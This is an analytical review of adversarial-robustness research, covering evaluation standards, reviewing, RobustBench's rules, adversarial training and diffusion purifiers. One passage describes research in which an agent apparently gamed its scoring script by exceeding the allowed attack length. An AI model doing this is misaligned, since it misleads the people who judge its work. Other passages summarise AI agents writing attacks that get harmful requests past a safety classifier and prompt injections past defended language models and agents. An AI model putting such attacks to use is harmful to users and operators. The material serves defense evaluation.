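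The requirement is therefore much harder to meet for some defenses than for others. Someone who improves adversarial training can run a standard tool and be fairly confident in the result, but someone who proposes a different kind of defense has to work out how to attack it and bears most of the risk of getting this wrong.

### AI agents as attackers

An automated search can only recombine the parts it has, so several groups have asked whether AI agents could do the creative work. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this on 75 implementations of image defenses. Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defenses with public code. They could get only 46 of these to run, which gave them 51 implementations. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose creators had rewritten published defenses to make them easy to analyze. An agent succeeds if its attack cuts the model's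 accuracy by more than half.

In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones. These are 2025 models, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Breaking a defense in the benchmark does not refute the paper that proposed it, because the benchmark sometimes uses simplified versions of defenses or suboptimal settings.

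An earlier version of the paper shows where agents got stuck. The best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in the form the attack needed. It extracted gradients from 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow.

Many of these failures would not affect a defense's own author, who already has working code. The agent broke about a third of the 31 defenses it got running. But when a defense's gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix, and that is the mistake inexperienced authors most need help with. The price was low, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense depending on the model.

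The newest results concern language models, which are harder to attack automatically than image classifiers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote and improved attack algorithms on their own, using the code and results of 33 published methods and a script that scored each new attempt under a fixed computing budget. One target was an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method got 48% of a set of harmful requests past it, and the agents' best method got 80%.

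The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The agents' best algorithms succeeded every time, while the best published method succeeded 82% of the time after conventional automatic tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on three other models, for the unrelated task of making a model produce random text.

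Most of this progress came from recombining and tuning known methods. The agents did much worse when they started with only one published method instead of 33. In one run, an agent stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by using a longer attack text than the rules allowed. Its score improved, but the attacks did not work better on new requests. An author who uses such an agent therefore still has to supervise it and keep some test cases hidden from it. Since both targets get their protection from training, the experiments do not show whether agents can break an unusual defense that hides its gradients.

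Other tools need no access to the model's weights. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write prompt injections against AI agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel. The language model uses the results of earlier attempts to guess what kind of defense is in place, then writes a new injection and tries it. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses this way. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter that detects injections, had stopped every attack in the standard fixed set, but 28% of the new attacks got through.

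Of the five defenses that performed best on the fixed set with the same agent, Progent was the only one the tool made no progress against. Progent restricts which actions the agent may take, unlike a filter. Its result is encouraging but limited, because *AutoDojo* simulates an attacker who does not know which defense is in place, and a white-box attacker might do better.

These tests are cheap. *AutoRISE* (2026), which uses a coding agent to develop attack programs, reports spending $116 on access to AI models. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that developing its prompt injections cost about $20, not counting a subscription to a coding agent. Researchers who propose defenses have begun to use such ready-made tools. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a protection for AI agents, adapts three open-source attacks and optimizes each separately against every defense it compares, including its own.

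### Does cheaper testing answer the complaint?

Cheap testing weakens the part of the complaint about labor and skill. An author with little experience of attacks can now get a much better test than the 2018 authors could, for less than the price of a conference ticket. In the invented example, cheap testing would bring back the two sound projects that the burden of testing had deterred, while still catching most of the unsound ones. An author can also run the test in the first month, when there is less work to lose, instead of the sixth. Reviewers can run the same tools, so submitting a weakly tested defense becomes riskier.

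Easier testing makes successful attacks more common, but the author still has nothing to publish when an attack succeeds. Only conferences and journals can change how they treat negative results.

It also doesn't establish how much testing is enough. Reviewers could agree to accept a particular tool as sufficient, but this would have the same weakness as a compulsory list of attacks. *Claudini* proposes agent-run attacks as the minimum that any new defense should survive, not as a substitute for further testing. If reviewers adopt that proposal, they will expect more of authors as testing gets easier, which will offset some of the effort saved.

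The tools also came too late for many authors whom the requirement may have discouraged. Yao and colleagues published their search in 2021, and agents that could break even a third of real image defenses appeared only in 2025. Anyone who gave up on a defense between 2018 and 2020 had to weigh the work of attacking it by hand.

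## Did empirical defenses become harder to publish?

Some of the main evidence for the complaint comes from Carlini, who wrote in a 2020 blog post that good papers on defenses for restricted threat models "never get accepted at conferences". In the same post he called the rate at which leading conferences accepted broken defenses "concerning". If he was right on both counts, conferences rejected some sound defenses while accepting unsound ones, so a defense's chances of acceptance depended on something other than how well it worked.

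### Narrow claims and high numbers

A defense can assume a restricted threat model and still be tested rigorously. Suppose a company runs an image classifier on its own servers, and outsiders can submit images but see only the answers. Someone who designs a defense for this company can reasonably limit the claim of robustness to attackers who don't know the model's weights. But the designer can't choose which attack those outsiders use, so the defense still has to be tested against the best attack anyone can devise under those conditions. Carlini draws the same distinction. The requirement as its advocates wrote it also leaves room for such papers, since authors must state a threat model and then attack the defense within it.

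A reviewer who rejects a paper because its threat model is too narrow is therefore applying a different standard, which demands excellent results in every threat model. Carlini thought that basically any paper claiming strong results on all threat models was "just incorrect and broken", and would have preferred small advances done well.

This standard works against careful authors. An author who attacks their own defense for months will usually report lower accuracy than one who tries for an afternoon. If reviewers can't tell whether the attacks were any good, the first author's 45% looks worse than the second's 80%. Strict testing lowers the reported accuracy, but that leads to rejection only if reviewers insist on high numbers. Authors face both pressures and may not care which one led to a rejection, but the difference matters to a conference, which could accept modest results without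 relaxing the test.

Carlini names none of the papers he had in mind, so nobody can check whether they were sound.

His estimate of fifty to a hundred submitted defenses per conference counts against the complaint, because it suggests that many authors evidently still thought defenses worth submitting two years after the attacks on the ICLR 2018 defenses. But the estimate doesn't distinguish between kinds of defense, so it probably includes variants of adversarial training and may include certified defenses. It also doesn't show how many of the papers were accepted.

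With that many submissions, even a moderate shortage of expert reviewers lets some bad evaluations through. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses and randomly assigns three reviewers to each. If half of the reviewers can tell a good attack from a bad one, one paper in eight, or about nine in total, has no reviewer who can check the evaluation. If 80% of them can, the expected number falls below one. These percentages are invented. Even a capable reviewer can be outvoted or run out of time.

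Conferences have since had to recruit reviewers quickly. ICLR (2025) reports 18,325 reviewers, 9,375 more than in 2024, so at least half of them had not reviewed for the conference the year before. This makes it harder to pass on experience from one year to the next, though these reviewers did not necessarily know less about adversarial examples.

Carlini also mentions many preprints that propose obviously flawed defenses and never get accepted. He calls this natural and isn't worried about it. These are also empirical defenses that couldn't get published, but the requirement is meant to keep out such flawed work.

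### What reviewers asked for

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of papers it accepts, including two whose defenses were among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues later broke. One of them, *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Hu et al., 2019), proposed a detector for altered images and reported "unprecedented accuracy" against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Carlini thought reviewers rewarded sweeping claims of this kind.

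The first NeurIPS reviewer liked the paper and acknowledged the effort put into its evaluation, but was not yet convinced. The reviewer objected that the evaluation used BPDA, the technique for getting around a missing gradient, on quantities whose gradient could be computed directly. The reviewer also asked for more attacks, including some designed to fool the detector, and suggested adapting the boundary attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. This suggestion was close to the attack that later reduced the detector's accuracy to below 1%, which also started from a misclassified image and searched toward the original.

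A second reviewer asked what would stop an attacker from generating altered images until one passed the detector. The third questioned the basic idea and the grammar but didn't mention attacks. The meta-reviewer, who summarized the decision, called it "a good paper addressing an important problem" and asked only for some discussion of another detection method. The authors' reply may have satisfied the two reviewers who asked about attacks. NeurIPS accepted a detector that failed against an attack much like one a reviewer had suggested.

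The first reviewer was also unsure of the results' practical significance, for a reason unrelated to adaptive attacks. The results were below those of adversarially trained networks, though the reviewer admitted that detection and classification are not directly comparable. A new kind of defense may thus have to compete with the best existing one from the start, which makes it harder to publish an early version of an idea that might improve later, even if the evaluation is flawless.

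The other defense assigns each class a codeword, so an attacker has to change several outputs at once to change the predicted class. In the NeurIPS meta-review of *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the meta-reviewer praised "very promising results", especially the CIFAR-10 results in the authors' reply to the reviewers. The meta-reviewer asked for a correction to a mathematical bound and didn't mention adaptive attacks.

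ICLR's acceptance of k-Winners-Take-All in 2020 is more surprising. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng write in the abstract of *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* that their change to the network "purposely invalidates" its gradient, and they present this as the source of the protection. Athalye and colleagues had shown two years earlier that spoiled gradients provide little protection. A defense that spoils gradients can still be robust for some other reason, so reviewers had no grounds to reject the paper automatically. But they should have insisted on a strong attack that works without exact gradients, like the one that later broke the defense.

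All three papers were accepted, so they can't show why others were rejected. They do show that around 2019 some reviewers asked for better adaptive attacks, and that a paper with a poor evaluation could still be accepted. The most direct evidence for the complaint would be reviews that reject a defense mainly because it lacks an adaptive attack. ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers on OpenReview, and such cases very likely exist, since reviewers raised the same objection to a paper that NeurIPS accepted. Nobody seems to have counted them. Each case would also need to be examined, because the rejected defense may have been a sound idea or one that would have failed within a week.

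### Impossible results at a security conference

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference, accepted a badly flawed defense in 2023 and another in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that both papers contain results that no defense could achieve. Their acceptance is surprising because security researchers take it for granted that attackers adapt, so their conferences should be the hardest places to publish a poorly tested defense.

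The 2024 paper reports more than 60% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from medium gray:

$$|x_j-0.5|\ \le\ 0.5\qquad\text{for every pixel value } x_j\in[0,1]$$

The attacker can therefore turn every test image into the same solid gray square while staying within the bound. The model then receives identical inputs that contain no information about the original digits. If it outputs "3" every time, it is right only on the images that showed a 3, which are about 10% of the total because the ten digits are about equally common. A defense that uses randomness might give different outputs for the same gray square, but they would be no more accurate on average. True robust accuracy at this bound can't exceed about 10% for any model,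 however its designers trained or protected it.

An impossible figure at a bound of 0.5 shows that the attacks in the evaluation missed an adversarial example that takes no computation to find. This does not strictly refute a claim about 0.3, the usual bound for MNIST, but it means that the attacks' failure to find examples at 0.3 is very weak evidence that there are none.

Another warning sign in the paper was that the defended model became more accurate under attack, which no competent attack should cause. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's attack paper, reports that on a set of spoken commands the model had 83.57% accuracy without an attack and 95.68% under a 20-step gradient attack. The defense's developers replied that their method removes noise from the input, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that in this case leaving the input unchanged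 would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

In one of the 2023 paper's plots, attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time even though they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The paper also reported that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image couldn't fool the classifier. In MNIST, almost every digit lies entirely within that area.

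Carlini broke the 2024 defense by changing one line of its authors' evaluation code. The code applied BPDA to the defense's main transformation, which made the attack fail. Removing BPDA brought accuracy down to 0%. The authors then said their released code was incomplete and added a component that the paper had not described. This component included a rounding step, a typical case for BPDA, but the new evaluation didn't use BPDA. Carlini added it and broke the defense again. When the authors supplied a third version, he broke it by disabling one line.

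The authors' code included the best-known adaptive technique of 2018, but they used it where it did harm and later left it out where they needed it. A reviewer who only checked whether the evaluation mentioned the right methods might have been satisfied. To catch the error, someone had to check whether the numbers were possible, which requires no code and very little specialist knowledge. Carlini concluded that the reviewers were either unable or too overworked to do the job.

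These two papers make it hard to argue that reviewers everywhere enforced the requirement strictly, but they can't establish an acceptance rate because a critic singled them out for their errors. In the same post, Carlini offers to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next adversarial-example defense at a top security conference before he does. He excludes machine-learning conferences with the remark "too many of those", apparently because he expected many defenses published there to be broken.

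These cases could still be compatible with the complaint. If careful authors give up when their own attacks succeed, while careless ones submit, the defenses that reach reviewers will be worse on average. Reviewers who miss the difference would accept bad defenses while good researchers work on something else. In that case, the problem is uneven enforcement, and consistently rejecting impossible results would reduce the careless authors' advantage.

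### What citation counts can show

Zhang argues that defenses face a stricter standard than attacks, and offers the only numbers so far on whether AI security research favors attacks. They come mainly from 16 systematization papers, which are surveys that organize the research on one topic. Zhang classified each work cited in these papers as attack, defense or other, based on its main contribution. After duplicates were removed, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attacks per defense. In a second set of 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 among the 15 for which Zhang could calculate one.

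The ratio varies widely with where the cited papers appeared:

| Venue | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| Security venues together | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| AI venues together | 1.12 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each have more defense papers than attack papers in Zhang's data, which seems at first to count against the complaint that empirical defenses became harder to publish. The attack papers of 2018 and 2020 drew their targets from these three conferences, so authors there had the most reason to expect scrutiny.

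However, many of those defenses are probably not empirical. Zhang counted 563 defense citations in the 16 surveys before removing duplicates, and 162 of them come from a survey on certified robustness. Another survey, on a mathematical method for protecting private data, adds 31 defenses and no attacks. About a third of the defense citations therefore come from two surveys of methods with mathematical guarantees.

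Leaving out the certified-robustness survey raises the overall ratio before removing duplicates from 1.40 to 1.92. The effect at AI venues could be similar, since research on certified defenses is published mostly at machine-learning conferences. If 100 of the 162 papers appeared at AI venues and in none of the other surveys, leaving them out would raise the ratio there from 1.12 to between 1.6 and 1.7. Zhang's figures for NeurIPS and ICML are therefore weak evidence of how empirical defenses fared.

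The choice of surveys also affects the result in the other direction. One survey, which covers attacks that don't need the model's weights, contributes 172 attack citations and only 5 defenses. Without it, the ratio falls from 1.40 to 1.10. That survey may also explain part of the extreme figures for computer vision. Zhang suggests that defenses in that field often struggled to gain lasting credibility, which would fit the complaint, but one survey with so many attacks on image classifiers could produce much the same pattern.

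Most of the 16 surveys cover other subjects, such as stealing models or extracting private training data. The second set contains five surveys on adversarial examples, but four focus on attacks in the physical world, such as printed patterns that confuse a camera. The fifth, a general survey from 2020 on image recognition, covers the subject closest to the complaint. It cites more defenses (45) than attacks (27), but it is too early to show any lasting effect of the requirement.

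The timing doesn't fit well either. In Zhang's data, attack papers began to outnumber defense papers around 2016, two years before researchers demanded that every defense be tested against adaptive attacks. The gap widened between 2017 and 2022 and was largest in 2021, so the requirement might have added to it. But the whole field was growing, which widens the gap in the number of papers even when the ratio of attack to defense papers stays the same. Zhang attributes the apparent narrowing after 2022 to the time it takes for surveys to cite new work.

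One figure, however, is weak evidence that defenses were harder to publish at the main conferences. About 25% of the defense papers appeared outside the security and AI venues, compared with 19% of the attack papers. But the difference is small, and the papers outside those venues include both preprints and papers from other peer-reviewed venues.

A larger set of surveys still wouldn't show what researchers submitted or what reviewers rejected because, as Zhang acknowledges, citations show only which papers survey authors chose to mention. Even a complete count of published papers couldn't isolate the effect of strict reviewing. Published attacks may outnumber defenses because attacks are easier to find, or because companies keep their defenses secret, another explanation Zhang considers.

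### The missing counts

Researchers were submitting defenses in large numbers in 2020, and conferences were still accepting some with poor evaluations in 2024, so the record does not support the claim that the requirement made empirical defenses nearly unpublishable. It is plausible that researchers who tested thoroughly and claimed little had a worse chance of acceptance than those who tested badly and claimed a lot. The evidence for this is Carlini's testimony and a few reviewers' remarks. A firmer conclusion would require counts of submissions and acceptances by year and type of defense, which nobody appears to have published.

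The available totals are too coarse to show whether empirical defenses became harder to publish. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of preprints and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. They then used a language model to narrow these down to 1,652 that might be about defenses. They accepted many false matches to avoid missing real defenses, and they don't break the total down by year.

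Carlini also kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had reached 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group there has continued the list with an automatic classifier, adding 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, or about 240 a month. Judging by their titles, some propose new empirical defenses, such as a detector that checks whether a model's answers on several tasks agree, and a method that protects models of images and text while they are in use. So researchers have not stopped proposing such defenses. But the list doesn't show whether defenses became harder to publish, because it mixes them with attacks and includes preprints, which don't have to pass peer review.

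Conference statistics have the opposite limitation, since they cover reviewers' decisions but not types of defense. At the 2025 meeting of NDSS, another leading security conference, machine-learning security was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers, but the figures from NDSS (2025) don't separate attacks from defenses. The conference accepted 16.1% of all submissions. ICLR accepted about 32% in 2025 and 27% in 2026, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*. Because most papers are rejected, rejected defenses are evidence of special strictness only if defenses are rejected at a higher rate than other papers.

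A researcher could make this comparison for ICLR now, because the public dataset *iclr decisions full* contains titles, abstracts and decisions, and includes withdrawn papers. They would have to identify the defense papers, separate adversarial training and certified methods from the rest, and compare each group's acceptance rate with the conference average each year. At an acceptance rate of 30%, 50 to 100 defense papers would yield 15 to 30 acceptances. If the acceptance rate for new kinds of empirical defense fell well below the average after 2018, and the rate for adversarial training did not, that would be evidence for the complaint.

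A lower acceptance rate would still not show that reviewers had rejected anything useful, because a stricter test is supposed to lower the acceptance rate of defenses that don't work. To find out, someone would have to properly attack a sample of the rejected defenses. That requires code that still runs, which is often unavailable even for published defenses.

Papers that nobody wrote are even harder to count. One could ask researchers which defenses they abandoned between 2018 and 2020, and why. Some would remember a defense they broke with their own attack, and others would remember one they never started because testing it would have taken too long. Only the second group could have had a defense that worked, but they would be least able to say whether it did because they never tested it.

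## Did the requirement concentrate research on adversarial training?

In April 2026, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench were all adversarially trained networks or combinations built around one. But the leaderboard's rules exclude several other kinds of defense, so it's unclear from the rankings alone whether researchers settled on adversarial training because it works or because the benchmark accepts it.

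### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make its average error $L$ on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimizing the largest error that an allowed perturbation can cause on each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

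The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. Their CIFAR-10 training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random starting point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Move every color value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the network's error, and bring any value that leaves the bound back inside it. Do this seven times.
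3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, using the correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, since the network has changed.

Step 2 needs seven gradient computations and step 3 one more, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

Step 3 holds the altered images fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin implies that this is harmless under certain conditions, because a step that reduces the error at the worst perturbation also reduces the worst-case error. Neural networks don't quite meet those conditions, and seven steps give only an approximate worst case, but the error on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

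Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on adversarial examples in 2014, using an attack with a single large step. At 8/255 this doesn't work. Mądry and colleagues found that the network learns to recognize the narrow set of examples that a one-step attack produces and stays defenseless against an iterative attack. The network also has to be large, because small ones trained against the iterative attack put every image in the same class.

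### Why it survived in 2018

An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with different weights. It has no filter, rounding step or random component for an attacker to work around, so standard attacks get a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues noted that their attacks succeeded on some images, as they should against a model that doesn't mask its gradients, and that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking.

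Mądry and colleagues also had evidence that their attack was close to the best available. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. It found many different perturbations, but all raised the error by similar amounts. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also published their models and invited others to break them.

The conjecture has held up well. The strongest attack in the original paper left the model with 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the lowest accuracy RobustBench lists for that model is 44.04%. By the time Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard, the top two entries in the open challenge differed by 0.03 percentage points. It also helped that the paper claimed much less robustness than was claimed for thermometer encoding.

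Athalye and colleagues noted that researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against one type of perturbation gave only limited protection against others.

### How a benchmark turned the requirement into entry rules

A leaderboard needs one test for everybody, while the adaptive-attack requirement calls for a different attack on each defense. Croce and colleagues resolved this by admitting only defenses on which a fixed test is likely to work. RobustBench excludes three kinds of model:

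- **Models whose gradients are zero**, for example because they round their inputs. Attacks that need no gradient are weaker, and BPDA, the technique of substituting an approximate gradient, is hard to standardize. Croce and colleagues knew of no defense that relied on zero gradients alone and achieved competitive robustness.
- **Models with random components.** Averaging over the randomness isn't always enough to attack them. They can also give different answers to the same image, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.
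- **Models that run an optimization loop on each input.** Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

For the rest, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, or *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* (2020) for short, introduced. Its settings are the same for every model. It runs four attacks in turn:

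1. A version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step sizes and tries to raise cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training.
2. The same algorithm with another measure of error, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake.

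The second attack guards against a simple form of masking. A classifier gives each class a score $z$ and picks the highest. If a designer multiplies all scores by 1,000, the answers stay the same, but the cross-entropy of a correctly classified image can round to zero, and the gradient vanishes with it. The second measure divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels out:

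$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of defenses that follow the rules. It left 18.50% accuracy on the k-Winners-Take-All model, which masks gradients on purpose. Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points after the gradient attacks, a sign that those attacks were missing adversarial examples. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered accuracy to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues then added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. They also accept tailored attacks from outsiders and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

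They explain that they valued reliable scores over accepting every possible defense, since an open leaderboard might drastically overestimate robustness. They acknowledge a "potential bias" and promise to lift the restrictions if someone develops reliable standard tests for the excluded defenses.

### Defenses that adapt at test time

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, two of the researchers behind RobustBench, soon examined adaptive test-time defenses, which the leaderboard's rules mostly exclude. These defenses do extra computation on each input, either to clean it or to adjust the network. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) wrote that the leaderboard's restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models" and attacked nine such defenses. The table shows seven of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

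| Defense | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the new test | Same network without the defense | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
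| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Adaptive denoising purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

The first four defenses started from an adversarially trained network and made it slightly less robust. The other two of the nine added about five percentage points of robustness to networks that had almost none.

The anti-adversary defense shows that a large reported gain can reflect no real improvement in robustness. It alters each image to make the network more confident in the answer it already favors. This rarely changes the answer, and so rarely corrects a mistake, but it makes the network so confident on all inputs that attacks relying on its scores fail. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the final answer, and it was equally successful with and without the defense.

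In two other cases, the original evaluation had misused AutoAttack. The defenses' developers ran it on the underlying network and then tested the resulting images on the defended network. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the original image, so most of the images in these tests were unaltered. The neural ODE's accuracy was 60.9% under this method, but fell to 52.2% when the most damaging perturbation for each image was kept, whether or not it had succeeded.

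Croce, Gowal and colleagues called the results disappointing but still considered the approach promising. They also found that the most effective attack varied by defense, which supports the leaderboard maintainers' position that no standard test existed for this family of defenses.

### Diffusion models as filters

Adaptive denoising purification stands out in the table because it took a network with no robustness at all to 33.7%. It belongs to a line of work called adversarial purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image. The best-known purifiers use diffusion models, AI systems that generate images by removing noise step by step. A purifier first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $z$:

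$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains after noise is added. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but too much may cause the purifier to change the image's content, such as turning a cat into a dog. Purification is attractive because it doesn't require retraining the classifier or deciding in advance which attack to train against.

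DiffPure, the leading defense of this kind, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2022. The best model on RobustBench in 2021 had 66.56%. If DiffPure's figure had been right, the rule against randomness would have kept the most robust defense off the leaderboard.

Its developers had tried to attack the whole system, but an exact gradient seemed to require storing every intermediate step, which takes too much memory, so they approximated it with the adjoint method. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead used the gradient of a purification process that removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps. With 200 attack steps and the gradient averaged over 20 random runs at each step, accuracy fell to 46.84%. The accuracy of another diffusion purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

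BPDA does badly here because it usually assumes that the filter returns nearly the same image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. AutoAttack also overestimated DiffPure's robustness, leaving it with 63.60% accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests. A leaderboard that admitted DiffPure and scored it this way would have overstated its accuracy under attack by at least 17 percentage points.

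Gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique from 2016, made exact gradients feasible. The attacker saves the intermediate images and the random noise but not the computation between them. The attacker then works backward from the last step, recomputing one step at a time and taking its gradient. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, used exact gradients against DiffPure. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) did the same and averaged the defended model's outputs over 50 random runs to get a stable result.

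| Test of DiffPure | How the attacker got the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened purification | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 42.75% |

The last three figures are close together, and each comes from only about 500 images, so some of the difference could be chance. A purifier based on a different kind of generative model, which runs 1,500 steps on each image, did much worse. Du and colleagues were the first to test it with exact gradients, and its accuracy dropped from a reported 54.90% to 6.08%.

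Randomness can also make a defense look too weak. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues ran the same attack but averaged the model's answers over 50 runs, and accuracy was 61.57%. They warn against counting an image as broken the first time the model gets it wrong, since the model may get it right on the next run. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how to treat randomness properly as still under debate.

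Much of DiffPure's remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes from tests with an attacker who knows the random draws that purifiers mostly keep the attacker from finding an effective direction and do little to remove the perturbation. They are still legitimate defenses, because a defender can draw fresh random numbers for each input. Purifiers are weaker still outside the usual threat model. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes with no fixed limit per pixel, though its own proposed purifier held up much better.

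### Did the exclusions lose anything of value?

None of these re-tested defenses would have competed with the leading defenses. At about 43%, DiffPure is roughly as robust as the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, and it needs far more computation per image. Most of the defenses that add test-time computation to a robust network made it worse.

Three more examples come from RobustBench, which lists some additions to adversarially trained models. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, raised the leading model's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. A tailored attack then lowered accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the model without MeanSparse. The same happened with MeanSparse on another model and with a neural ODE like the one in the table above.

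Exclusion also did not end research on purification. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls diffusion purification "a leading approach" to defense, and *NADD* (2026) evaluates a new purifier with the kind of attack Lee and Kim recommended. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages. It uses exact gradients for the diffusion steps and also tries a longer attack, which did 15 percentage points more damage against one purifier, although that check covered only 20 pages.

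The excluded researchers did lose access to RobustBench's independent evaluation of submitted models. DiffPure's 70% figure, for example, stood until Lee and Kim re-examined it. Such re-examinations take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time for one attack on a diffusion purifier, tested on 100 images. Researchers now have a fairly settled way to attack these purifiers, so the organizers' condition for lifting the ban is closer to being met, but an attack can still take days.

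Nobody can say what researchers would have built if the leaderboard had accepted these defenses from the start. The purifiers can protect an existing classifier whose owner can't afford to retrain it, an advantage that a robustness score doesn't measure.

### What the concentration produced

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2018. All the figures below except the last come from RobustBench.

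| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Original method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, a new training formula | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2021 | Extra photographs, data augmentation and a larger network | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
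| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer with synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

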